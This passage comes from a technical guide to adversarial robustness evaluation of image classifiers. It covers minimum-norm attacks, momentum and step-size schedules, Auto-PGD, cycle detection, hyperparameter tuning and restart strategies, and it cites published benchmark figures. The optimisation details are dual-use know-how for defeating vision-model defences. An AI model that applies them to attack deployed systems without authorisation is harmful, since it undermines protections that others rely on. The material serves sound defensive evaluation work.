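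In dynamic norm minimisation attacks such as DDN and FMN, the success test must also be adapted to the defence, because its result decides whether the norm bound shrinks or grows. A wrong result moves the bound the wrong way during the search, whereas a faulty test in a fixed-budget attack may miscount the results but lets the evaluator retest the saved images. The test must therefore run the complete defence on the image exactly as the attacker would submit it, after clipping and any rounding to 8-bit values.

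For example, in the three-pixel classifier with rounded inputs, an ℓ∞ perturbation just over 0.05 is enough to turn (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) into (0.4, 0.3, 0.8) after rounding, which the classifier gets wrong. Without the rounding, the smallest successful perturbation is 0.071. An attacker who left the rounding out of the success test would overstate the distance by more than 40%.

A search that ignores a defence's detector can make the defence look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose the detector rejects any image where the winning class leads by less than 0.05. A successful attack then needs a margin of −0.05, which takes an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.131. If the search checks only whether the classifier is wrong, the bound settles near 0.109 and the detector rejects the resulting image. An evaluator who reports 0.109 as the smallest successful perturbation understates the defence's robustness.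 An evaluator who runs the detector only on the final image records a failed attack and may count the input as robust, although a slightly larger perturbation would succeed.

Now suppose the detector also rejects leads above 0.40 as suspiciously high. At DDN's starting bound of 1, the image fools the classifier, but its lead is far too large, so it fails the complete test. The usual rule then raises the bound, which doesn't reduce the lead. The rule relies on larger perturbations being more likely to succeed, which isn't true with this detector. The attacker can instead start from a small bound, or raise or lower the bound depending on why the image was rejected.

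FMN needs particular care with a new loss because it uses the loss value to choose the direction, test for success and estimate the distance to the boundary. For example, the logit-matching loss that beat the detector in "The Odds are Odd" is never negative, so no input would ever pass FMN's built-in success test. The attacker has to test for success using the defence's actual decision, and has to choose the first bound in another way because this loss does not measure the distance to the boundary.

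A defence with random outputs makes the test noisy. If a barely changed image fools the defence 5% of the time and the attack tests images like it at 100 steps, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will succeed, and the attack will record its tiny norm as the minimum. Lucky successes also lower the norm bound, while unlucky failures raise it. With γ = 0.05 and one test per step, these effects balance where the defence errs about 49% of the time, which may be far from the error rate the threat model requires.

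A better test runs the defence several times and requires, say, nine errors in ten runs. If the attacker already averages gradients over random draws, the same forward passes also provide the predictions, so the stricter test may need no extra computation. The evaluator should still test the final image with fresh draws, because the attack selected that image for passing the test on earlier draws.

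### How masked gradients inflate the distance

In a fixed-budget attack, a useless gradient leads to a failed attack. In a minimum-norm attack, it often leads to a success at too great a distance. The bound keeps growing until even a poor direction crosses the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the attack moves at an angle θ to the shortest route, it travels

$$\frac{d}{\cos\theta}$$

instead of d. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with the shortest route, so the distance would be about 55 times too long, if the range of valid pixel values allowed it.

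A minimum-norm attack can succeed on every image without finding the smallest perturbations. When Rony and colleagues ran the full Carlini–Wagner attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, it succeeded on every image, with a mean ℓ2 distance of 2.08. Taking the smallest perturbation from three attacks for each image lowered the mean to 1.69. DeepFool succeeded on 91.6% of images, but with a mean of 4.96. At a bound of 1.5, the network's robust accuracy would have been 93.1% if measured with DeepFool alone, compared with 67.3% using the three attacks together.

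The differences can be even larger in ℓ1. Pintor and colleagues measured these median distances on the same network and on another that its developers had trained for provable robustness:

| Attack | Mądry network, one group of settings | Mądry network, best run per image | Provable network, one group of settings | Provable network, best run per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 225.7 | 3.08 | 312.3 | 109.4 |
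| BB | 49.8 | 5.81 | 47.0 | 5.44 |
| FMN | 4.18 | 2.95 | 4.99 | 1.96 |

The FAB figures seem to conflict with Croce and Hein's claim that the attack does not suffer from gradient masking. FAB ignores the gradient's length, which protects it from badly scaled logits, but it still needs the gradient to point in a useful direction. Croce and Hein ran it with 100 restarts on MNIST, while Pintor and colleagues used three starting points and a different implementation. The fall from 225.7 to 3.08 on the Mądry network suggests that FAB can find small perturbations there, but only from some starting points or with some settings.

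### When a fixed bound is the better choice

If the threat model specifies one bound, finding the exact minimum for every image can waste computation. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests, PGD with 100 restarts took about 31,900 seconds for 1,000 images at five bounds, or roughly 6,400 seconds per bound. FAB with the same number of restarts took about 12,100 seconds for all five bounds. PGD was faster for a single bound, and FAB was faster for two or more if PGD was run from scratch at each. A minimum-norm attack can narrow the gap at a single bound by stopping once it succeeds within that bound.

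PGD may also find slightly more errors at the chosen bounds. On a reduced version of ImageNet, average accuracy in ℓ∞ was 26.9% under PGD and 27.8% under FAB, and in ℓ2 it was 31.8% under PGD and 33.2% under FAB. In ℓ1, FAB found more errors, with average accuracy of 38.1% compared with 40.6% under PGD.

A fixed bound is more clearly the better choice against defences with random outputs, because FAB and other minimum-norm attacks return images too close to the decision boundary to fool the model reliably. Adversarial training in Mądry and colleagues' form also needs a fixed bound, because its inner problem is to maximise the loss within the allowed region.

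Running PGD on the same images as a minimum-norm attack helps check the minimum-norm results. If PGD finds an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the minimum-norm attack should find one at a distance of at most 8/255 from the same image. If its distance is larger, it missed a closer adversarial example, and the evaluator should use the size of PGD's perturbation instead.

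## Momentum and step-size schedules

The attacker can also vary the step size or use earlier gradients. Basic PGD does neither, which keeps it simple, but it can stop improving before it reaches even the nearest maximum.

### Why a fixed step size stalls

One pixel is enough to show the fault. Suppose that changing it by δ gives the loss

$$L(\delta) = -(\delta-0.03)^2$$

which is highest at δ = 0.03. PGD starts at 0 and takes sign steps of 0.02. The gradient is positive at 0 and at 0.02, so the attack moves to 0.02 and then to 0.04. That is past the maximum, so the next step returns to 0.02. From then on the points alternate between 0.02 and 0.04, with a loss of −0.0001 at both, and running the attack for longer doesn't help. Halving the step to 0.01 takes it from 0.02 to the maximum at 0.03.

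The gradient shrinks near the maximum, so a step along the raw gradient would shrink too. The sign step discards the gradient's length, so the attack can get closer to the maximum only with a smaller step size.

In a real attack, the norm bound holds many of the other values in place while this happens. If a second pixel's loss is highest at a change of 0.20 and the ℓ∞ bound is 0.10, its change climbs to 0.10 and the projection keeps it there. The changes to the two pixels then alternate between (0.02, 0.10) and (0.04, 0.10). Points that repeat like this are called cycling iterates. Without momentum or randomness, PGD computes each point from the previous one alone, so once it returns exactly to an earlier point, it repeats the same sequence forever.

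The simplest remedy is to shrink the step on a fixed schedule. FMN uses cosine decay for both its step size and γ, so its steps shrink smoothly towards zero. In a 100-step attack, the step size falls to half its initial value at step 50 and to about 2% of it at step 90. The steps add up to about 50 times the initial size, so an attack that may have to cross the whole ℓ∞ region, a distance of 2ε, needs an initial step of at least 0.04ε. Random step sizes would also break a cycle, but the attack would keep jumping around the maximum unless the steps shrank over time.

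### Momentum

Momentum bases each step on a running sum of gradients instead of the latest one alone. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added it to the basic iterative method:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Setting μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method. Dong and colleagues chose μ = 1, which makes $g$ the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. They divide each gradient by its ℓ1 norm because gradients vary in size from step to step, and a few large ones could otherwise dominate the sum. They also set α to ε divided by the number of steps, so the attack can't leave the ℓ∞ ball.

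Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient entries on four successive steps are 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Sign steps without momentum move the pixel up, up, down and up. With a momentum decay factor of μ = 1, the running sums are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, so the pixel moves up every time, despite the negative gradient on the third step.

Momentum does not stop an attack with a fixed step size from oscillating around the maximum, however. In the one-pixel example, the normalised gradient is always +1 or −1. With steps of 0.02 and μ = 1, the attack visits 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and 0, then repeats the cycle. The accumulated gradient carries it past the maximum in both directions, so it swings three times as widely as it does without momentum and never gets any closer to the maximum.

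Dong and colleagues were mainly interested in transferred attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and uses them against another. They attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs at an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, taking ten steps in the iterative attacks. The table shows how often the images fooled Inception v3 and several other networks.

| Network tested | FGSM | Basic iterative method | With momentum |
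|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |

Momentum at least doubled the basic iterative method's success rate on every network except Inception v3, which the attacker had used to make the images. Without momentum, the images transferred less well as the number of steps grew, which suggests that the attack was exploiting quirks of Inception v3. With momentum, the success rate stayed high. Dong and colleagues also found that momentum made successive perturbations point in more similar directions, which they think helps the attack escape maxima that exist in only one network. They also offer a simpler explanation, that steadier directions produce perturbations with a larger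 ℓ2 norm, which may transfer better even if the attack has not found better maxima.

The white-box figures are weak evidence about whether momentum helps an attacker with full access, because the basic iterative method already succeeded on every image and momentum could not raise the success rate.

Robust models leave more room for a difference. Croce and Hein tested a form of momentum that carries forward the last move of the image instead of a sum of gradients:

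$$z^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x^{t}+\alpha^{t} g^{t}\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x^{t} + 0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^{t}) + 0.25\,(x^{t}-x^{t-1})\big)$$

Here $g^t$ is again the direction of the current step, such as the sign of the gradient. The new point combines three quarters of an ordinary PGD step with a quarter of the previous move.

They ran PGD with and without this momentum on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, with cross-entropy as the loss. With the step size fixed at ε/4, momentum lowered average accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. On 24 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, it changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction. It helped more on several MNIST models, lowering accuracy by up to about 1.2 points. Momentum therefore helps a white-box attack only slightly, but it helps much more when the attacker has to make the images on a different network.

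Later variants of momentum are also designed to improve transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) adds up gradients from several points near the current image, spaced along the direction of the previous gradient. Each extra point requires another forward and backward pass, which a white-box attacker could use for more steps instead.

Conjugate-gradient attacks also combine the current gradient with the previous search direction, but they recalculate the weight on the previous direction at every step based on how the gradient has changed. Croce and Hein's comparison did not include these attacks, so its results do not show whether the recalculation is worthwhile.

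### Auto-PGD: adjusting the step to the attack's progress

A timetable such as cosine decay shrinks the step whether or not the attack is still making progress. Auto-PGD (APGD) checks first. It uses the momentum update above and starts with a very large step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole ℓ∞ region at once. At certain checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
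2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. A smaller step makes the search more local, so Croce and Hein have it resume from the best point known.

In the one-pixel example without momentum, the loss is equal at 0.02 and 0.04, so no step raises it once the attack is alternating between them. The first condition then applies, and a step of 0.01 reaches the maximum. The second condition detects cycles that the first one misses. For example, an attack might cycle through five points, with the loss rising on four of the moves and dropping sharply on the fifth. About 80% of the steps raise the loss, so the first condition doesn't apply, but the best loss never improves.

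In a run of N steps, the first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later gap is shorter than the previous one by 3% of N, but never shorter than 6% of N, and fractional checkpoints are rounded up to the next step. For 100 steps, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores with the initial step size for at least 22 steps, and can halve the step size more often later. If it does so at every checkpoint up to 93, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/64. To satisfy the 75% rule at step 41, at least 15 of the 19 steps since step 22 must raise the loss.

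Because the checkpoints depend on N, the attack behaves differently when it is given more steps. On four models, Croce and Hein found that with more steps the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. With fixed-step PGD, the loss tended to level off after relatively few steps, so the total number of steps was a poor indicator of the attack's strength.

They then compared APGD with six versions of PGD on the 43 models. The PGD versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the average accuracy under APGD and under PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which was most often the best of the six.

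| Loss | PGD, momentum, ε/4 | APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The count in the last column is a demanding test of APGD because it compares APGD with the best of six PGD settings on each model. However, the average gain from APGD is only one or two percentage points, compared with more than five from switching its loss from cross-entropy to DLR.

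APGD's greater advantage may be that users don't have to choose the step size. The best fixed step size differs between models, as in these results for PGD with cross-entropy loss and no momentum.

| Model | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.8% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| "Free" adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | 45.6% | 48.8% | 43.3% |
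| Adversarial interpolation training, CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 71.4% | 62.5% | 69.4% |

On the last model, a fixed step of 2ε beat APGD by almost seven points. Croce and Hein found that APGD was beaten mostly on models where this extreme step size worked best. They suspect that these defences mask the gradient, so that huge steps, which amount to an "informed random search", work better than following the gradient closely. But neither step rule came near the full AutoAttack, which reduced accuracy on the same model to 36.5%. When a step size that ought to be far too large works best, the evaluator should suspect a problem with the gradient or the loss and not simply adopt that step size.

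The comparison doesn't show which part of APGD causes the gain. APGD always halves the step and returns to the best point at the same time, so the returns might account for most of the gain or none of it.

### Cycle detection, and whether plain PGD beats APGD

Detecting cycles can also save computation. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) keep PGD's fixed step and stop the attack on an image as soon as it returns to an earlier point. The remaining steps would only repeat the same points, so stopping early doesn't change the result. The method detects repeats by storing a hash of each perturbation, a short code computed from it, instead of the perturbation itself.

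They tested cycle detection on 12 robust models with up to 1,000 steps per image and a step size of ε/4. It reduced the number of steps by between 1.7% and 96.4% and left robust accuracy unchanged on every model. The ordinary PGD baseline already stopped at the first success, so nearly all of the saving came from images on which the attack failed. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps on every model. On two CIFAR-100 models, most of the failed attacks never cycled, and checking for repeats made the test up to 2% slower.

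The cycles lay on the boundary of the allowed region, as in the two-pixel example. In one cycle of length two on a CIFAR-10 model, the signs of successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.7. No gradient entry was zero, so about 85% of the signs stayed the same and 15% flipped. Roughly 460 of the image's 3,072 values moved back and forth, while the norm bound kept the rest fixed.

Cycle detection works only if each point fully determines the next. Momentum breaks this condition because the next step also depends on earlier ones. A changing step size also breaks it. So does a defence with random outputs, because the gradient can differ when the attack returns to the same image.

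Once the attack enters a cycle, further steps of the same size only revisit the same points. Doldo and colleagues tried jumping to a new random starting point after each cycle. They did not test halving the step size and continuing, which solves the one-pixel example.

They also compared PGD with APGD and concluded that plain PGD is often the stronger attack. Each method could use up to 500 steps per image, which APGD divided among five restarts. The table shows robust accuracy under each attack and the share of steps that cycle detection saved in the 1,000-step test.

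| Model | Steps saved | APGD | PGD | PGD with a restart after each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | 46% | 69.35% | 62.02% | 61.92% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 95% | 70.09% | 59.05% | 58.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96% | 58.38% | 59.61% | 59.34% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 96% | 38.46% | 38.93% | 38.68% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 96% | 48.41% | 48.19% | 47.85% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (EDM) | 2% | 56.48% | 45.02% | 45.03% |
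| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (TRADES) | 2% | 51.01% | 40.30% | 40.33% |

PGD without restarts beat APGD on five of the seven models, and on four of those by more than seven percentage points. Doldo and colleagues note that they ran AutoAttack's APGD code unmodified, without tuning it for these models, and that they used only cross-entropy loss and CIFAR models. They also state that APGD is not always inferior. They recommend running PGD first because it is fast, and using slower attacks only on the images on which PGD fails.

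There is also reason to doubt the largest gaps. Croce and Hein had tested the Carmon2019 model at the same bound, with the same loss and with five APGD runs of 100 steps, and measured 61.47% accuracy. That is almost eight points below the 69.35% that Doldo and colleagues later reported for APGD. For PGD with a step of ε/4, the two papers nearly agree, at 61.86% and 62.02%. Doldo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If the earlier APGD figure is right, APGD is slightly stronger than PGD on this model, and a problem with the later APGD runs might also account for the gaps of more than ten points on three other models. The claim that PGD often beats APGD is unconfirmed until someone repeats those runs.

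Doldo and colleagues also call the original comparison between the two attacks not completely fair, because PGD could have used its steps better by restarting as soon as it cycled. Their results suggest that restarting would have changed little. Restarting after cycles lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points, and it didn't help on the two adaptive smoothing models. On Carmon2019, half of the failed attacks ran for at least 442 steps before they ended, so few would have cycled within the 100-step runs of the original comparison.

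### Cyclical step sizes

A decaying schedule ends with tiny steps around one maximum, which may be a poor one. A cyclical schedule raises the step size again so that the attack can leave. Despite the similar name, this has nothing to do with cycling iterates. A two-stage version of cosine decay divides K steps into two halves and runs through the full decay in each:

$$\alpha^{k} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{A}{2}\Big(1+\cos\dfrac{2\pi k}{K}\Big) & 0\le k<K/2\\[2ex] \dfrac{A}{2}\Big(1+\cos\dfrac{2\pi (k-K/2)}{K}\Big) & K/2\le k<K\end{cases}$$

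With K = 100, the step size starts at A, falls to 0.1% of A by step 49, and jumps back to A at step 50. The jump is called a warm restart because the attack continues from the point it has reached, whereas an ordinary restart begins again from a different starting point. The steps add up to about 51A, compared with 50.5A for a single cosine decay from A, so the two schedules allow almost the same total movement.

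Whether the jump helps depends on where the attack is. Suppose the loss, as a function of the change to one pixel, has a low peak at 0.02 and a higher one at 0.07, with the lowest point between them at 0.045. The first stage ends near the low peak. At 0.019, the gradient is positive, and a step of 0.03 takes the attack to 0.049, from where it can climb the higher peak. At 0.021, the gradient is negative, and the same step takes the attack to −0.009, farther from the higher peak. A jump can also take the attack away from the best peak, so it has to keep the best point from every stage.

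Warm restarts can be combined with Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current image, at the point where the accumulated momentum would take it:

$$v^{t+1} = \mu v^{t} + \nabla_x L\big(x^{t}+\alpha^{t}\mu v^{t},\,y\big), \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x^{t}+\alpha^{t}v^{t+1}\big)$$

Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would carry the input, to detect an overshoot before it happens. After a warm restart, the larger step size also moves this look-ahead point farther from the current input.

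A cyclical schedule might beat a fixed step only because it includes some decay. A fair test has to compare it with a single decay, using the same loss and optimiser. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) made four such comparisons as part of a larger search in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*. They ran FMN on nine robust CIFAR-10 models and tuned the settings separately for each combination. The optimisers were stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which scales each value's step by its recent gradients. The table shows average robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255.

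| Optimiser and loss | Single cosine decay | Cosine decay with warm restarts |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, margin | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Adam, margin | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SGD, cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Adam, cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Warm restarts were slightly worse in all four pairings and did not give a lower accuracy on any of the nine models in any of them. The differences are too small to show that restarts do harm. Floris and colleagues tuned on only 100 images, and every model's accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.02, so with SGD and the margin loss the whole difference could come from one image. Still, the results show no benefit from the cycle itself. The search included SGD with Nesterov momentum, but the published results do not separate its effect, so they do not show whether combining it with warm restarts helps. The results also come from a minimum-norm attack, and a cyclical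 schedule might behave differently in PGD with a fixed bound.

### Tuning the steps in dynamic norm minimisation

Attacks such as FMN adjust the norm bound and the image together, so a poor step size can disrupt both. If the step is too long, the image keeps crossing the decision boundary, and if it is too short, the image changes too slowly to keep up with the shrinking bound. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets the step sizes automatically for each model.

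A modular version of the fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack makes the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule replaceable. The loss can be margin, cross-entropy or DLR. Plain gradient descent can use either cosine decay or a rule that cuts the step size when an image's loss stops improving, while Adam and the related optimiser AdaMax run without a separate schedule. The three losses and four optimiser settings give 12 combinations.

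For each combination, the program searches for good values of the step size, the momentum and a few other settings. It tries eight sets of values spread across the allowed range, then fits a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation from the settings. It uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose 24 further trials. Mura and colleagues then take the three combinations with the smallest median perturbations and test them on 1,000 images that they did not use for tuning.

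The table shows accuracy at 8/255 for four of their nine CIFAR-10 models. The APGD column gives the better result from its cross-entropy and DLR versions, both run without restarts.

| Model | Original FMN | APGD | Top tuned combination | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (M1) | 74.4% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (M2) | 71.6% | 68.7% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
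| WideResNet-70-16 (M6) | 66.4% | 63.1% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-18 (M9) | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |

On all nine models, accuracy was 1.9 to 3.9 points lower under the top combination than under the original FMN. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN beat APGD on seven of the nine models, but that count uses whichever of three combinations did best on the test images. The combination ranked first during tuning beat APGD on four models, tied on one and lost on four. It also beat APGD on each of three ImageNet models at 4/255, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The tuned attack is therefore about as strong as APGD at a single bound, and it also gives the whole curve of robustness against perturbation size.

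It is harder to tell how much of the improvement over the original FMN comes from better steps, because HO-FMN also replaces FMN's ℓ2-normalised step with a sign step and drops the initial estimate of the distance to the boundary. Of the 27 top combinations on CIFAR-10, 22 also used the DLR loss instead of the original FMN's margin loss. The original FMN may also have been weaker than it needed to be, because it ran with an initial step size of 1, although Pintor and colleagues had used 10 to 1,000 for ℓ∞ attacks.

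Tuning did not find one best momentum value. On CIFAR-10, the top combinations with gradient descent used values from 0 to 0.875. On one model, the best combination used 0.73 and the second best used no momentum. Their median perturbations differed by less than 1%, but they also used different losses. In the earlier version by Floris and colleagues, the tuned momentum for SGD never exceeded 0.041.

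The schedule seems to matter little among well-tuned attacks. Gradient descent with cosine decay and the DLR loss was among the top three combinations on every CIFAR-10 model and came first on six. It uses FMN's original optimiser and schedule with a different loss. The third-best combination's median perturbation was never more than 3% larger than the best one's. For five of the 27 combinations, the best step size found was the smallest in the search range, so even smaller steps might have done better. Mura and colleagues published only the top three combinations for each model, so their results don't show how much a bad schedule would weaken the attack.

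One tuning search for HO-FMN took about 263 seconds with 128 images and 200 steps per run, so 12 searches would take about 53 minutes per model on the same hardware. After tuning, HO-FMN took about 5 seconds to run on 128 images, while APGD took 18 to 20 seconds to find the smallest successful bound for the same images in five runs. The median perturbations were 0.053 for HO-FMN and 0.054 for APGD. This difference is too small for the APGD search to resolve, because halving a range of 32/255 five times locates the bound only to within 1/255. HO-FMN therefore saves time if the evaluator can use the same settings on many images, but not on a single small batch.

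None of these studies tests APGD's step rule inside FMN or DDN, and it might not work there without changes. When the bound shrinks, the projection pulls the image back and can lower the loss even if the step size is right. APGD would count that as a failed step. It would also return to the point with the highest loss, which may lie outside the new bound. Exact cycle detection has a similar problem, because an attack that returns to the same image won't necessarily repeat its steps if the bound has changed.

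Mura and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ perturbations and only models from RobustBench, which discourages defences that mask their gradients. Their program can choose a better loss or step size, but it cannot supply a missing derivative or change the test for a successful attack to account for a detector. For a defence that needs either change, an evaluator would have to make it first and then tune the steps again, since settings that suit one gradient estimate may not suit another.

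## Restarts and the compute budget

Even with a good loss and step rule, the result of a run can depend on where it starts. The evaluator can repeat the attack from other starting points, but each repeat takes as much computation as the first run. That computation could instead be used for longer runs, more target classes or a more accurate gradient.

### Counting the results of several runs

An input counts as broken if any run breaks it. A minimum-norm attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation from all its runs. The table shows invented distances for four images, in units of 1/255.

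| Image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Distance to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | no success | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

At a bound of 4/255, each run alone breaks two of the four images, leaving 50% accuracy. Together the three runs break three images, so the measured robust accuracy is 25%. Reporting the average of the runs, or the best single run, would ignore an adversarial example the attack had already found. At a fixed bound, later runs need to cover only the images that no earlier run has broken.

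If the defence makes random choices, each extra run is also another chance of a lucky error, so retesting the successes matters even more.

### How many restarts are enough

Suppose that one run from a random start breaks a certain image with probability p. The chance that at least one of R independent runs breaks it is

$$1-(1-p)^R$$

| p | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
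| 0.2 | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | nearly 100% |

Ten restarts are therefore plenty for some images and almost useless for others. Since p differs between images, the expected robust accuracy after R runs is an average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^R$$

Adding restarts can reverse which of two models appears more robust. In a hypothetical example, two models are each tested on 100 images. The first has a jagged loss, and each attack run has a 20% chance of succeeding on each of 80 images. The other 20 have no adversarial example. On the second model, every run succeeds on 47 images, each run has a 20% chance of succeeding on each of three others, and the remaining 50 have no adversarial example. After one run, the expected accuracy is 84% for the first model and 52% for the second. After ten runs, it is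 29% for the first and 50% for the second.

Real models show the same contrast. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested two defences that add a penalty during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3.

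| Model | 40 small steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Restarts alone lowered accuracy by 25 and 34 percentage points on the first two models, but by less than 5 on the adversarially trained one. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 100 restarts lowered accuracy from 7.6% to 6.7% at a bound of 16/255. These small drops fit Mądry and colleagues' finding that PGD reached similar losses from 100,000 starts. If nearly every start leads to the same result, p is close to 0 or 1 for most images, and repeating the run changes little.

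Better step settings also helped the attack on the jagged models. They had already lowered the logit-squeezing model's accuracy by about 32 points in a single run, whereas the 10,000 restarts could take up to two million gradients per image. However, when Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images, they found that for some images only a small share of starting points led to a high loss.

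Accuracy can stop falling after a few restarts even if many more restarts would break some of the remaining images. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports that accuracy on one of its logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 models levelled off at nine restarts and takes this as a sign of robustness. But if each run has a 0.1% chance of breaking an image, nine runs have less than a 1% chance of breaking it. The evaluator can estimate how many images one more run would break. If the latest run broke none of 500 surviving images, the average chance of breaking each one is probably below 0.6% per run, so one more run should break at most about three of them.

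The average p can also mislead. Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), ran AutoAttack with 100 random seeds on 18 images that it had previously failed to break but their own attack had broken. All 100 runs failed on ten of the images. The other eight were broken in 5% to 47% of runs, and the average success rate over all 18 was 12.6%. If every image had that average p, ten runs would break about 74% of them, but 100 runs broke only 44%.

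### Choosing better starting points

A uniform random start changes each pixel value independently, and on a large image the effects of those changes on the logits mostly cancel. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, instead choose starting points that change the model's output. For each restart, they draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, collect the weights in a vector w, and take a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits:

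$$x^{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x^{k}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, w^{\top} z(x^{k})\big)\Big)$$

Output diversified initialization usually takes two steps of size ε, then starts PGD from the resulting point. On one CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits at different starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with uniform starts. Two ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, because they pushed every start towards the same kind of error.

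The two-pixel classifier from the discussion of targeted attacks shows why restarts help. The true class has logit 0, its rivals have logits $z_A = -1+8\delta_1$ and $z_B = -1.5+20\delta_2$, and each pixel can change by at most 0.1. Only class B can overtake the true class, but PGD with the margin loss raises the logit of whichever rival is ahead. A uniformly random start puts class B ahead 37.5% of the time, so ten restarts would almost certainly succeed.

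If the effect of each of the two pixels is spread evenly over 1,000 pixels, the attack can still reach the same logits by moving all the pixels in a group together. But in a uniform start the changes cancel, and class A's lead over class B stays close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Class B is practically never ahead, so repeating uniform starts no longer helps. An output-diversified start moves all of class B's pixels in the same direction, up or down with equal chance, so it succeeds half the time.

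Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start with equal computation, by shortening PGD by two steps. Each attack had 20 restarts.

| Adversarially trained model | Uniform starts | Output-diversified starts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The benefit carried over to a minimum-norm attack. With ten restarts of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the average ℓ2 distance on the ImageNet model fell from 1.58 to 1.32.

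On six other CIFAR-10 defences, increasing the number of uniform starts from one to 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Replacing the 20 uniform starts with diversified ones lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points. The defence with the largest drop, from 56.5% to 39.5%, fell from third place among the six to last. An evaluator who had seen only the small drop from uniform restarts might have concluded that the search was complete.

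A single diversified start can be worse than a uniform one, because its random direction may be useless. The method therefore suits an evaluator who can run several restarts. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.45% with 20 runs of 20 steps, or 400 gradients per image. An earlier tuned PGD attack had reached 44.51% with up to 180,000 gradients.

### Loosening the bound during a run

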